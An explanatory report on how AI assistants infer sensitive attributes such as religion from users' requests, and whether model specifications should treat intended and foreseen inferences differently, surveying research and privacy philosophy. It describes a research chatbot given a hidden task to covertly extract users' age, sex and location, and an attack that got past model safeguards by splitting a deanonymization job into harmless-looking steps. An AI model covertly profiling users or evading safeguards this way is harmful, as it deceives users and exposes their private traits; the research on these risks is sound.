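# Intended and foreseen inferences about people in the rules for AI assistants

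## The question and a worked example

People tell AI assistants a good deal about themselves, and an assistant can often work out more than they tell it. Here, an inference is a conclusion about a person that goes beyond what the person stated. (Engineers also use the word for running a trained model.) Some inferences concern sensitive attributes, which are facts such as religion, health, ethnicity, politics or sexual orientation that are especially risky to expose. Several companies that build assistants publish a model specification, a document setting out how their AI models should behave, and whoever writes one has to decide what it should require about these inferences. One option is to treat inferences that somebody sets out to obtain more strictly than those that follow from other work. Whether a specification should make this distinction is an open question, and a small example shows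 why it is hard to answer.

It is Ramadan, the month in which observant Muslims fast from dawn to sunset. A user asks an assistant for a week of dinners to eat after sunset this month, and does not mention religion. The example could continue in four ways.

1. The plain plan. The assistant suggests seven dinners, the same ones it would suggest to anybody who eats late. That the user is probably Muslim follows from the request, but nothing in the plan uses it.
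2. The pork-free menu. The assistant concludes that the user is Muslim and leaves out pork for that reason.
3. The religion log. The developer, meaning the business that built the meal-planning app on top of the model, has told the assistant to record each user's religion. The assistant plans the dinners and also writes "Muslim" in the user's profile.
4. The caterer's note. The user wants the dinners delivered, so the assistant writes to a caterer on the user's behalf. The note never mentions religion, but the caterer works it out.

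The "probably" matters. The user might be a nurse on late shifts, or someone whose Muslim in-laws are staying for the week.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from an office. Alice asks an assistant to draft a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has not described her role, her relationship with the manager or her health, but a language model with general knowledge of workplaces can plausibly infer all three. The paper splits the process into two hops. The first extracts facts the user stated (dinner is after sunset this month), and the second adds general knowledge to reach a new conclusion (the user is Muslim). Only the second hop is an inference. The distinction is useful but gives less protection than it might appear to, because a product that stores only the stated fact can still draw the conclusion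 later.

### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen

An inference is intended when it is an end in someone's plan, or a means to an end. The religion log is the obvious case, because the developer wants to know each user's religion, perhaps for its own sake and perhaps to sell advertising. The pork-free menu is less obvious. The end is a dinner the user will want to eat, and the assistant infers the user's religion as a means to that end.

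A foreseen inference is one that somebody expects to follow from a plan that does not need it. Anyone who launches a meal planner can predict that some requests will reveal the user's religion, but the planner would work just as well if they did not. The inference in the plain plan is therefore foreseen, assuming the model draws it at all, which has to be tested by experiment. An inference that nobody expected is unforeseen.

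The caterer's note is more awkward because the caterer draws the conclusion and the assistant only supplies the clues. Whether the inference counts as foreseen depends on whether anyone on the sending side thought about what a stranger could infer from the note, and developers now have less excuse for not thinking about it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested for what they call inferential leakage, meaning cues in an assistant's reply that let a third party work out an attribute the reply never states. They gave five current models the stored memories of invented users, including three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, and asked for replies to routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. A second model, which could not see the memories, then guessed the sender's private attributes. The cues for Islam included a halal meal, no pork in shared dishes and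 a quiet space for prayer.

Telling the models not to overshare helped only partly. Under that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the attribute, but the guesser's first guess was still right in 21.0% of test cases. That figure counts a case if any of five replies led to a correct first guess, and subtracts the rate for users whose memories lacked the sensitive records. Across the five models, it ranged from 13.0% to 33.4%.

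Those numbers do not quite apply to the caterer example, because Huang and colleagues counted only cases in which the task required nothing from the sensitive records, and a caterer has to know when to deliver. They measured exposure that the assistant could have avoided, such as a request for halal food that nobody had asked it to make. The caterer's note may contain some avoidable exposure too. The assistant also has some choice in how it words the necessary details. In their hotel example, an assistant acting for a diabetic guest can ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication. An assistant writing to a caterer could likewise ask for delivery at half past seven without mentioning the sun.

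### Four stages at which a rule could apply

A rule about sensitive inferences could apply when an assistant forms, stores, acts on or passes on such an inference. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish three stages (generation, retention and transmission) and discuss acting on an inference under the heading of purpose. This report treats acting as a separate stage because, in the pork-free menu example, the assistant forms an inference and acts on it without storing it in a profile or passing it to a third party.

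| Version | Status of the inference | Stages involved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | Foreseen | Forming, if the model forms it at all |
| Pork-free menu | Intended, as a means | Forming, acting |
| Religion log | Intended, as an end or a means | Forming, storing |
| Caterer's note | Foreseen or unforeseen; the caterer draws it | Passing on |

Users seem to react differently at different stages. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories and asked how comfortable they were with various uses. Average comfort on a five-point scale was 3.75 for the AI company using an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools that take actions for the user. The sample was small, American, fairly young, and very familiar with AI. Each question also paired a recipient with a purpose, such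 as advertisers with advertising, so the scores don't distinguish discomfort about who learns something from discomfort about what they do with it.

In the interviews, participants disliked it when the system stored a single request as a lasting trait; one complained that a thing mentioned once became "a large core memory". A week of late dinners is similarly thin evidence of a lasting trait. When the system acted on what it had inferred, one participant minded visible recommendations less than quiet changes in how it talked.

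Researchers reward different things when an assistant handles a user's unstated religion. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on 1,936 queries in which the right answer depends on something the user revealed only indirectly, in an old conversation on another subject. One category covers religion and culture, and its sample query asks for good nacho toppings. To pass, the assistant has to find the old conversation, infer the attribute and let it shape the answer, presumably by leaving out bacon for a user whose history points to Islam. State-of-the-art models gave a suitable answer only about half the time, which Okite and colleagues treat as a serious shortcoming. *LUCid* rewards using the inference in an answer to the user, whereas Huang and colleagues would count "no pork" as a leak in a message to a dinner organiser who did not need to know it and could guess the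 user's religion from it.

Ordinary safeguards also work least well when an assistant passes information on. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists three typical ways in which an AI agent breaks a user's privacy, and one is to omit the sensitive fact but disclose enough context for the recipient to deduce it. A filter that checks outgoing messages has trouble catching this because the message may contain no sensitive data.

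### What a model specification is

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan describes model specifications as documents about intended model behaviour and distinguishes them from system prompts, the instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation. A system prompt usually contains operational details, such as which tools are available. A specification is usually written for human readers, and the model may not have access to it when it responds.

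It affects behaviour mostly through training. Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), has a crucial role in training the company's Claude models and, in its own words, "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Developers can train a model on such a document in several ways. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason explicitly through the safety rules before it answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues first trained a model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, then trained it further on examples of the assistant following the specification. The paper calls this second step the standard approach.

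Their result bears on the dinner request because the reason a specification gives for a rule may matter as much as the rule. Two models with identical training examples could end up with different values, depending on how the earlier documents had explained the behaviour in those examples. If the examples included an assistant that silently leaves pork off a menu, one model might learn to use whatever it can work out about people, and another might learn to be helpful without drawing attention to anyone's faith.

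Developers also use specifications to test models. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, turned OpenAI's specification into 596 short test conversations covering 225 of its clauses, each with a note on what compliance would look like. An automated grader scores the model's response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, though Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The grader has only the conversation and the response to go on, so it could catch an assistant that opened with a remark about the user's faith, but not distinguish a menu that avoids pork because of an inference from one that happens to feature chicken. A rule against forming an inference is therefore much harder to test in this way than a rule about what the assistant writes.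 The first full version of the suite also leaves out agentic settings, in which an assistant takes actions such as emailing caterers.

Two further features of these documents affect the example, and the first is how they rank instructions. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and the model should obey them unless one of OpenAI's higher rules overrides them. (OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026, but the main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities.) An assistant told to log religion would therefore do so unless a higher rule forbids it.

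The second is scope. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the specification covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory. A specification can forbid the assistant from writing "Muslim" in a profile. But if a separate program reads the transcripts overnight and fills in the same field, the model has done nothing wrong, and a specification for its behaviour can't address the problem.

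### The puzzle

Suppose a specification forbade assistants to draw sensitive inferences on purpose but tolerated those that arise as by-products. The rule has a respectable precedent in the principle of double effect, which holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect but not as an end or a means. It also handles two of the versions well, since it forbids the religion log and allows the plain plan.

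The other two cases are the problem. The pork-free menu uses the user's religion as a means, so the rule forbids it, yet it is hard to see who is worse off. The user gets dinners they can eat, and nobody else learns anything about the user. If the guess is wrong, the user can ask for dishes with pork. Being misread has some downside, and a cautious assistant could ask whether there are foods to leave out, but this doesn't look like the kind of injury a firm prohibition is meant to prevent.

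The caterer's note passes because nobody wanted the caterer to learn anything, but a stranger now knows the user's religion. That may not matter, or the caterer might also supply the user's office and mention it there. Huang and colleagues count any such inference by a recipient as a privacy violation because nobody can undo the disclosure.

A defender of the rule can reply that double effect concerns harms, and leaving out pork harms nobody, so the principle doesn't rule out the menu. In the caterer's case, the defender can say that even an unintended harm needs a good enough reason, and a careless note may not have one. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on considerations other than intention, namely whether the inference does any harm and whether the assistant could have avoided it.

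Intention may still matter. The religion log and an ordinary chat history containing the request for late dinners are both stored on a server, and someone could draw the same conclusion from either. Many people would object more strongly to the log, and there are two reasons they might. They may think it wrong to set out to list people by religion, even if no one ever opens the list. Or they may object only to the list's use, and see the developer's intention as a sign that such use is more likely.

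## What language models infer about people, asked and unasked

A rule that treats intended and foreseen inferences differently assumes that models draw both. Strong evidence going back to 2023 shows that models infer things about people when asked. There is weaker evidence that they do so unasked, partly because researchers usually find out what a model has inferred by asking it.

### Inference on request

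Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test of how well language models infer personal attributes from text, in *Beyond Memorization*. They took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled them by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then asked nine language models to infer the same attributes from the comments. The paper illustrates the task with an invented comment by someone who always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn" on their commute. GPT-4 placed the commenter in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

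GPT-4, the best of the nine, matched the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling, and they estimate that a model does the same work 240 times as fast at a hundredth of the cost. Models therefore make it cheap to infer about a whole forum what a patient reader could always infer about one person.

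The 85.5% comes from a test that left out people whose comments revealed little, because Staab and colleagues picked forums where people tend to reveal things about themselves and scored only the attributes that a human labeller had felt quite certain about. The labels are also educated guesses by people who could see which forum a comment came from and could search the web for the harder cases. None of the eight attributes falls in the special categories of data under European law, which include health, religion and sexual orientation, although place of birth is a fair clue to ethnicity.

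The models rarely refused. Meta's Llama-2 models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different filter.

In another experiment, Staab and colleagues built a chatbot with a public task, to be an engaging conversational partner, and a hidden one, to find out where the user lived, how old they were and their sex. In each round the bot privately noted what it had inferred so far and planned its next remark, then sent the user a friendly message. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal the answers, because a trial on real people would have raised serious ethical concerns. Over 224 conversations the bot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. The inference is as clearly intended as in the religion log, since somebody wrote the hidden task, but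 the user sees only a pleasant chat. Such inferences also have commercial value. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) observes that once chatbot companies sell targeted advertising, demographic inference becomes "an operational profiling mechanism".

The original method, Staab and colleagues' direct prompt, still does well after three years. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two other profilers on synthetic users labelled with the same eight attributes. The three scored between 86.7% and 88.7%, and the direct prompt scored highest. All three ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the lack of progress may be weak evidence about current models.

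Their results on real Reddit users are more useful because the correct answers came from users' own profile tags, and the researchers filtered out comments that stated the answer outright. The direct prompt still got age and sex right about 92% of the time. Khan and colleagues' own profiler links each guess to the posts behind it, typically about 3% of what the user had written. A model that saw only those posts was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts picked at random. A few remarks therefore reveal much more than the rest of what a person writes. All of this evidence comes from social media, a limit that *SPARC* (2026) also points out in the standard datasets, and people may write differently to an assistant.

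Models can also infer personal information from photographs. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models that accept images on 36 privacy-related attributes. It found that the main source of risk was reasoning, which lets models link details across pictures, rather than perception alone. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested location inference on 525 ordinary photographs without location metadata. General features of a scene mostly narrowed the location to a broad area, while small distinctive details gave the precise spot. The paper's defence edits a few of those details so that models infer a plausible but wrong location.

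Inferring someone's age and city also helps to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had a model summarise people's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, into profiles of stated and inferred facts. They removed names and other direct identifiers and gave each profile to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users and was wrong about 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. These users were easy targets because they had all linked to their LinkedIn pages and so had not been trying to hide. As far as the researchers could verify, the agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from published interviews in which the publisher had withheld their names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied a similar attack to all 1,250 interviews in the same collection and found solid evidence of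 an identification in 53.

Lermen and colleagues describe how an earlier attack on the scientists' interviews got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into steps that each looked harmless. Any rule about purpose is hard to apply to such an attack, because the purpose belongs to the whole job and the model may receive only one step.

Most defences alter the text before a model sees it, with mixed results. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to blank out the place names it detected, GPT-4 still located about 55% of the writers, down from 86%. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewrites the most revealing words, then appends a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model begin its answer with a refusal. On open models this cut accuracy from around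 50% to below 5%. Finding the string requires the model's token probabilities, so only the rewriting can be used with closed models. The string stops the model from giving the answer, but the model may still be able to work it out.

Other defences work less well. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) found that several rewriting tools had a negligible effect on whether the provider could match prompts to their authors when users sent them through a service that hides their names. *AgentDoxx* (2026), which tests agents on 822 synthetic interview transcripts, warns that a defence can look effective in what an agent writes while the agent's searches still reveal identifying clues.

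Models can also be confidently wrong. In the case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models misjudged an author's age, and their confidence did not track their accuracy. The author did not fit the stereotype, and asking the models to explain their guesses did not correct the mistake.

### Looking for inferences nobody requested

The request for a Ramadan dinner plan contains no question about religion, and a model could write the menu without concluding anything about the user. To find out whether models draw such conclusions anyway, researchers have looked inside them. A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the user from those numbers.

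In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open model from Meta.

1. They had two language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given attribute, such as 2,400 conversations for gender. The prompt for a male user asked for a conversation that "reflects this user's gender".
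2. They fed each conversation to Llama-2-Chat and added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice: "I think the gender of this user is". At the last token of that sentence they copied the activations, which come to 5,120 numbers at each layer.
3. They trained a classifier for each category. It gives every number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In symbols, p = σ(w · x), where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and σ the squeezing function.
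4. They tested the classifiers on the fifth of the conversations that they had held back from training.

At the best layer, the probes' accuracy ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age. Accuracy generally rose with layer depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were picking up more than the wording.

They also tried to change the model's representation of the user. They trained a second set of probes, added the probes' weights to the model's activations as it wrote, and checked whether its answers shifted to suit a different sort of person. They used 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which sort of user at least 93% of the time. In one case, the model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user to low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.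 The model can therefore act on a representation of the user's class when someone strengthens it, but this experiment doesn't establish whether it does so in an ordinary chat.

The unfinished sentence in step 2 is a problem here because a model that has just read "I think the gender of this user is" has in effect been asked the question. Its activations at that point may hold an answer it would not otherwise have prepared. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) goes further by having the model state the gender. It describes a user who enjoys lifting heavy weights, has the model fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style box, and traces which parts of the network produced the answer "male". The paper calls its test data "relatively contrived".

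Chen and colleagues' second set of probes reads the activations at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added. These probes reached 91% to 96% and are the better evidence that a model represents something about the user without being asked.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, examined what language models infer about a user when the only clue is a stereotype. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three small open models. A simulated user said hello, with or without stating an age, gender, race or class, and then asked for advice over six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, such as bread, and others matched a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users. They trained the probes only on the greetings, which contained no stereotypes, and included an extra category for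 "no information".

Stereotypes strongly affected the probes' results. When users had not stated their race, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics and in 7.4% of neutral ones. On Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure was 24.6% with stereotypically Asian topics and zero with neutral ones. Even when users had stated their gender, the Llama probe classified them as a different one in up to 38.6% of the conversations whose topics suggested a different gender.

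A test that only asked the models direct questions would have missed this inference. When users asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about K-pop and Korean street food.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers used the same unfinished sentence as Chen and colleagues, so they were also prompting for an answer. Their probes also gave false readings on neutral conversations, drifting towards "child" for two of the models. And the activations may reflect a general association between miso soup and "Asian" rather than a conclusion about this user. The festival story seems to show more than that, but a loose association could also influence a story.

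### The dispute over the probes

The published accuracies looked less impressive after October 2026. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little unless we know how well someone could do without looking inside the model. Garg calls this the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Only in the gap between them, called the headroom, can a probe show that the model has inferred something beyond the surface of the text. If the floor is 95% and the ceiling is 100%, a probe that scores 97% has covered two of the five percentage points of headroom.

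To set a baseline for user attributes, Garg trained a classifier that counts short strings of text in the conversations Chen and colleagues had used, with no access to Llama-2-Chat. It scored between 92% and 98%. Every probe that used the unfinished sentence scored within the margin of error of that baseline. The probes that read the user's own message are better evidence for unasked inference, and all of them scored slightly below it.

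This is because a language model wrote the conversations under instructions to make the user's gender or age show, so the wording reveals them. Some of these cues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. If the probes lost less accuracy in the same test, that would be evidence that they detect something beyond wording.

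The same comparison with a text classifier supports other probes. In a well-known study of whether models represent truth, a text classifier trained on statements about numbers was no better than chance at judging translations from Spanish, while the published probes got 97% right. The user-attribute probes have no result this strong, and Garg concludes that their accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" that the model represents the user's attributes.

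A model may still have inferred an attribute that the wording alone reveals, since any inference from a text has to rest on the text. But a high probe score cannot show whether the model has concluded "this user is a woman" or merely retains the words from which someone else could conclude it, and a rule about forming inferences depends on that distinction. The steering experiments are unaffected, because Garg's method does not test whether a model uses what a probe can read. The stereotype study is also in a somewhat better position. Garg did not reanalyse it, but its probes learned from greetings and still responded to miso soup, and a classifier that relied only on the wording of the greetings should have had no basis for doing so.

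The other challenge comes from Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026). In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, they used 8,011 real chats between AI models and 1,500 people in 75 countries who had reported their own demographics. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to pick each user's demographic category from a single conversation, and compared its results with always guessing the most common group. The F1 scores below measure accuracy from 0 to 100.

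| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the guessing baseline only on gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models did slightly better than guessing in some later layers. If a model cannot name a user's religion when asked, it seems unlikely to have inferred it silently. However, Kimi's extended reasoning was switched off to save money, which may have lowered its accuracy.

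This figure is compatible with the 85.5% from Reddit because the two tests measured different things. Staab and colleagues scored only attributes that a human could identify from a person's comments, whereas the 2026 study scored inferences about every user from one chat, whether or not it contained a clue. If most of what someone's posts reveal comes from about 3% of them, a single conversation about pets will usually contain nothing so revealing. Accuracy also depends on the attribute. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), about 67% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences about users' current residence received a high score, compared with 45% for family composition. The request for dinners after sunset during Ramadan is unusual in containing a strong clue, so a low average is a poor guide to how accurate inferences from it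 would be.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also added requests for advice to the end of the conversations, such as what salary to ask for. The significant gaps in recommended salary averaged $360 between the demographic groups furthest apart, while individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier chat explained far more of the variation than demographic group did. The models recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about job hunting. Younger people talk about job hunting more, so on average they got slightly lower figures. This disparity can arise without a model inferring anyone's age, so a specification that forbade inferring age would not remove it.

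### Cues that reach other people

In the caterer's note, someone other than the assistant draws the conclusion. Huang and colleagues built *InferPriv* to test such cases. They combined ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine requests, and dropped implausible pairs such as pregnant men, which left 950 test cases. The attributes were six health conditions (type 1 diabetes, hypertension, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome and gout), two religions (Judaism and Islam), financial distress and low income. Each user had 27 ordinary memories, with three records that pointed to the sensitive attribute mixed in at random.

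The rate of inferential leakage is the share of cases in which any of five replies gives the attribute away, minus the same share for replies written without the sensitive records. The subtraction corrects for the fact that a guesser may name diabetes by luck or because something else about the user suggests it. A case counts as direct leakage if any of the five replies contains the attribute's name or a synonym.

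The first pair of columns gives the results when the models were told only to personalise the reply, and the second pair gives the results when they were also told not to overshare. "Guessed" means the guesser's first guess was right.

| Model | Named | Guessed | Named, privacy instruction | Guessed, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
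| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy instruction almost stopped most of the models from naming the attribute but had much less effect on the cues. It reduced usefulness only slightly, since replies still met the needs that mattered to the task at least 90% of the time. Letting GPT-6.1-Sol reason for longer did not help when it already had the instruction.

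The two kinds of leakage overlap, because a reply that names an attribute, such as diabetes, also lets the guesser identify it. Without the privacy instruction, most of what the guesser learned from Muse-Spark-1.3 could have come from replies that named the attribute. The clearest evidence of leakage through cues is therefore GPT-6.1-Sol's score with the instruction, since none of those replies named the attribute. Even that score is a worst case, because the guesser was a language model that saw five replies and was told to look for private facts. A real travel coordinator gets one reply, and few are told to look for such facts.

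These results are less informative about what the assistant itself infers. Of the 30 sensitive records, 24 named the attribute, so the assistant often had nothing to infer. Huang and colleagues checked this by removing the name of the attribute and leaving only the details, such as the insulin and glucose monitors listed in a tax record. Under the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol leaked almost as often as before, at 20.6%. When the assistant revealed the user's diabetes to the hotel, it may have concluded that the user was diabetic, or it may have thought only that insulin needs a refrigerator.

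The cues were also partly prompted. The basic instructions told every model to use the memories and accommodate the user's relevant needs, so a model that requested a low-salt meal was partly doing what it was told. But nobody asked it to let the recipient learn the reason. A developer who had run this test could foresee such leaks. GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet-5.5 tended to leak the same attributes on the same tasks, and for both models, six of the ten attributes leaked at least a fifth of the time in at least half of the tasks that did not need them.

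### Guesses that become records

An assistant with memory can also make a passing guess look like a fact. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from one respondent to an American census survey. Each simulated user held 80 conversations with an assistant. In one version the assistant could read summaries of earlier conversations, while in the other it wrote the same kind of summaries but could not read them. Its instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged inferences about the user.

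The researchers describe a loop. The assistant's memory holds a value or a hint, such as the user having mentioned changing shifts. In a later conversation, the assistant assumes it is true. The user confirms it, adds a detail, corrects it or lets it pass, and the next summary records the result. The assistant had instructions to record only what the user had said, but its summaries also included things it had introduced itself and the user had not corrected.

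In the first conversation, when the memory was empty, the assistants with and without memory drew out personal facts at the same rate. In later conversations, the rates were the same in the user's opening message and differed only after the assistant replied. After that reply, users stated an attribute outright in 18.5% of their messages to the assistant with memory and 12.1% of their messages to the one without. By the end of the run, a model that read the accumulated summaries could infer more about the users whose assistant had memory, and the gap was generally still growing.

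Kaneko and colleagues tested whether the loop is self-reinforcing by removing every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's replies in ten further conversations. Later disclosure fell by roughly twice as much as expected if each mention affected only the user's next message.

Most of the values the assistant carried forward were correct, so this example mainly shows how true facts accumulate, but wrong values are hard to remove. Suppose the user is a night-shift nurse, and the assistant mistakenly infers from her late dinners that she is observing Ramadan. Some weeks later, it says she must be looking forward to Eid, the festival that ends Ramadan. She can say "I'm not Muslim", which reveals something about her religion, or ignore the remark and leave the error in the record.

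Refusing to discuss the matter did not work either. In a version of the simulation where users avoided stating their attributes, users without health insurance declined to talk about insurance more often than insured users did. After a refusal, the model's next guess moved towards "not covered", which exposed some uninsured users and mislabelled some insured ones.

The users in the main experiment were language models, which may be more agreeable than people, though a pilot with eight human participants found results in the same direction. The measure of what the record reveals comes from asking a model to infer all 24 attributes, so it covers only inference on request. During the conversations, the assistant also made assumptions about its users that nobody had requested, and some of them were saved in the record.

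Kaneko and colleagues then tried several remedies on two of the models. Anonymising the user's messages or the stored summaries reduced what the record revealed, but also removed much of the benefit of memory. The best remedy was a short instruction not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm a personal attribute unless the user had raised it. It reduced what a reader could infer to about the level of an assistant without memory, and the replies were just as helpful. The instruction restricts only what the assistant says, and it worked whether or not the model had drawn a conclusion about the user.

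## Whether drawing an inference can wrong someone

The doctrine of double effect applies only to acts that have a bad effect. If working out that a user is probably Muslim doesn't wrong the user, it hardly matters whether anyone meant to work it out. Philosophers disagree about whether an inference can wrong the person it concerns, and much of the dispute is about what people give up when they make information public.

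In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched a web app called Radar. Once a Twitter user signed up, Radar monitored the public tweets of everyone that user followed and alerted the user if somebody seemed to be in distress. It did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. As Rumbold and Wilson (2018) recount in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, the charity explained that the app read only public tweets, so "user privacy is not an issue". Within a couple of days petitioners accused Radar of collecting and sharing sensitive information about people's mental health, and the app shut down permanently nine days after its launch.

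### What follows from public information

The charity's explanation matches an influential view that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson set out in *The Right to Privacy* (1975). Thomson held that the owner of a picture intentionally waives the right to privacy over it by inviting people to look at it, making them look, or simply letting them. An owner who wants nobody to see the picture still waives the right, unintentionally, by leaving it where a visitor would have to go to some trouble not to look, or where nobody could be expected to know that it belonged to anyone.

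Rumbold and Wilson think the same reasoning covers inferences, which Thomson did not discuss. If the picture shows its owner at high school, a viewer may be able to work out which school and how happy the owner was there. If the owner no longer has a claim over the picture, they seem to have none over those conclusions either.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends this extension as the Inference Principle, under which anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his main example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith does not realise that this reveals a kidney problem, which he would not want Tom to know about. Mainz argues from four premises that Tom may draw the conclusion anyway.

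1. Tom legitimately knows that Smith is on dialysis, because Smith chose to tell him.
2. Tom legitimately knows that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, because he read it in a textbook.
3. Putting the two together is an unobjectionable step.
4. If a situation is unobjectionable, so is anything that arises from it by unobjectionable steps.

The last premise resembles Robert Nozick's theory of justice, which holds that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just distribution by just steps. The third premise is the one critics should reject, and the comparison with Nozick does not support it. Someone who thinks Tom needs Smith's permission to draw the conclusion will say that at least one step was objectionable.

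Mainz has two other arguments for it. First, merely having a thought does not seem like something that can violate a right. Second, Thomson held that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him", so any violation must lie in how the knower found out. Mainz thinks the principle also covers software, and gives another example in which a data scientist trains a model on public data and uses it to predict how his neighbour votes from the pickup truck the neighbour keeps boasting about.

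The principle concerns only privacy, so using an inference to manipulate voters could still be wrong. It also requires that the starting information be obtained legitimately. If Tom had asked about the dialysis to learn about the kidneys, knowing that Smith would miss the connection, Mainz suggests that Tom would have obtained the information by deception and the principle would not apply. For the same reason, it probably doesn't apply to the chatbot that Staab and colleagues gave a hidden task, and it might not apply to the religion log if the app hides its interest in its users' faith. The agent's purpose therefore matters even on the most permissive view, but only when it makes the questioning deceptive.

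### Whether people can waive a right by accident

Rumbold and Wilson reject Thomson's claim that people can waive privacy rights unintentionally. They argue that people can waive a right only on purpose. Someone who carelessly leaves their keys in their car still owns it. Therefore, if a person did not know that others could infer something from their public information, and would have wanted it to stay private, they keep a right over it.

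They imagine Annabel, a famous actress who keeps a rare genetic disorder secret. To promote medical research, she posts her DNA online under her own name, unaware that a specialist could detect the disorder from it. A researcher called Brian detects it and tells the newspapers. Most people would agree that Brian wrongs her, but they may object only to his publicizing the inference and not to his drawing it.

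In a variant of the case, nothing is published. Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces the disorder from the stories she tells. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Holmes infringes her right by making an effort to deduce it, even if he never tells anyone. They admit that this is surprising, and they limit the claim. Nobody has a duty to avoid an inference they can't help drawing, as when a friend who claims to have trained as a chef serves a bad coq au vin. Infringing a right may also be justified overall, as it might be when someone works out that their sister has lost her job and tells the family so that they can support her. And the duty covers only information that one has reason to think the person wanted to keep private, which would include Annabel's disorder but not her eye colour.

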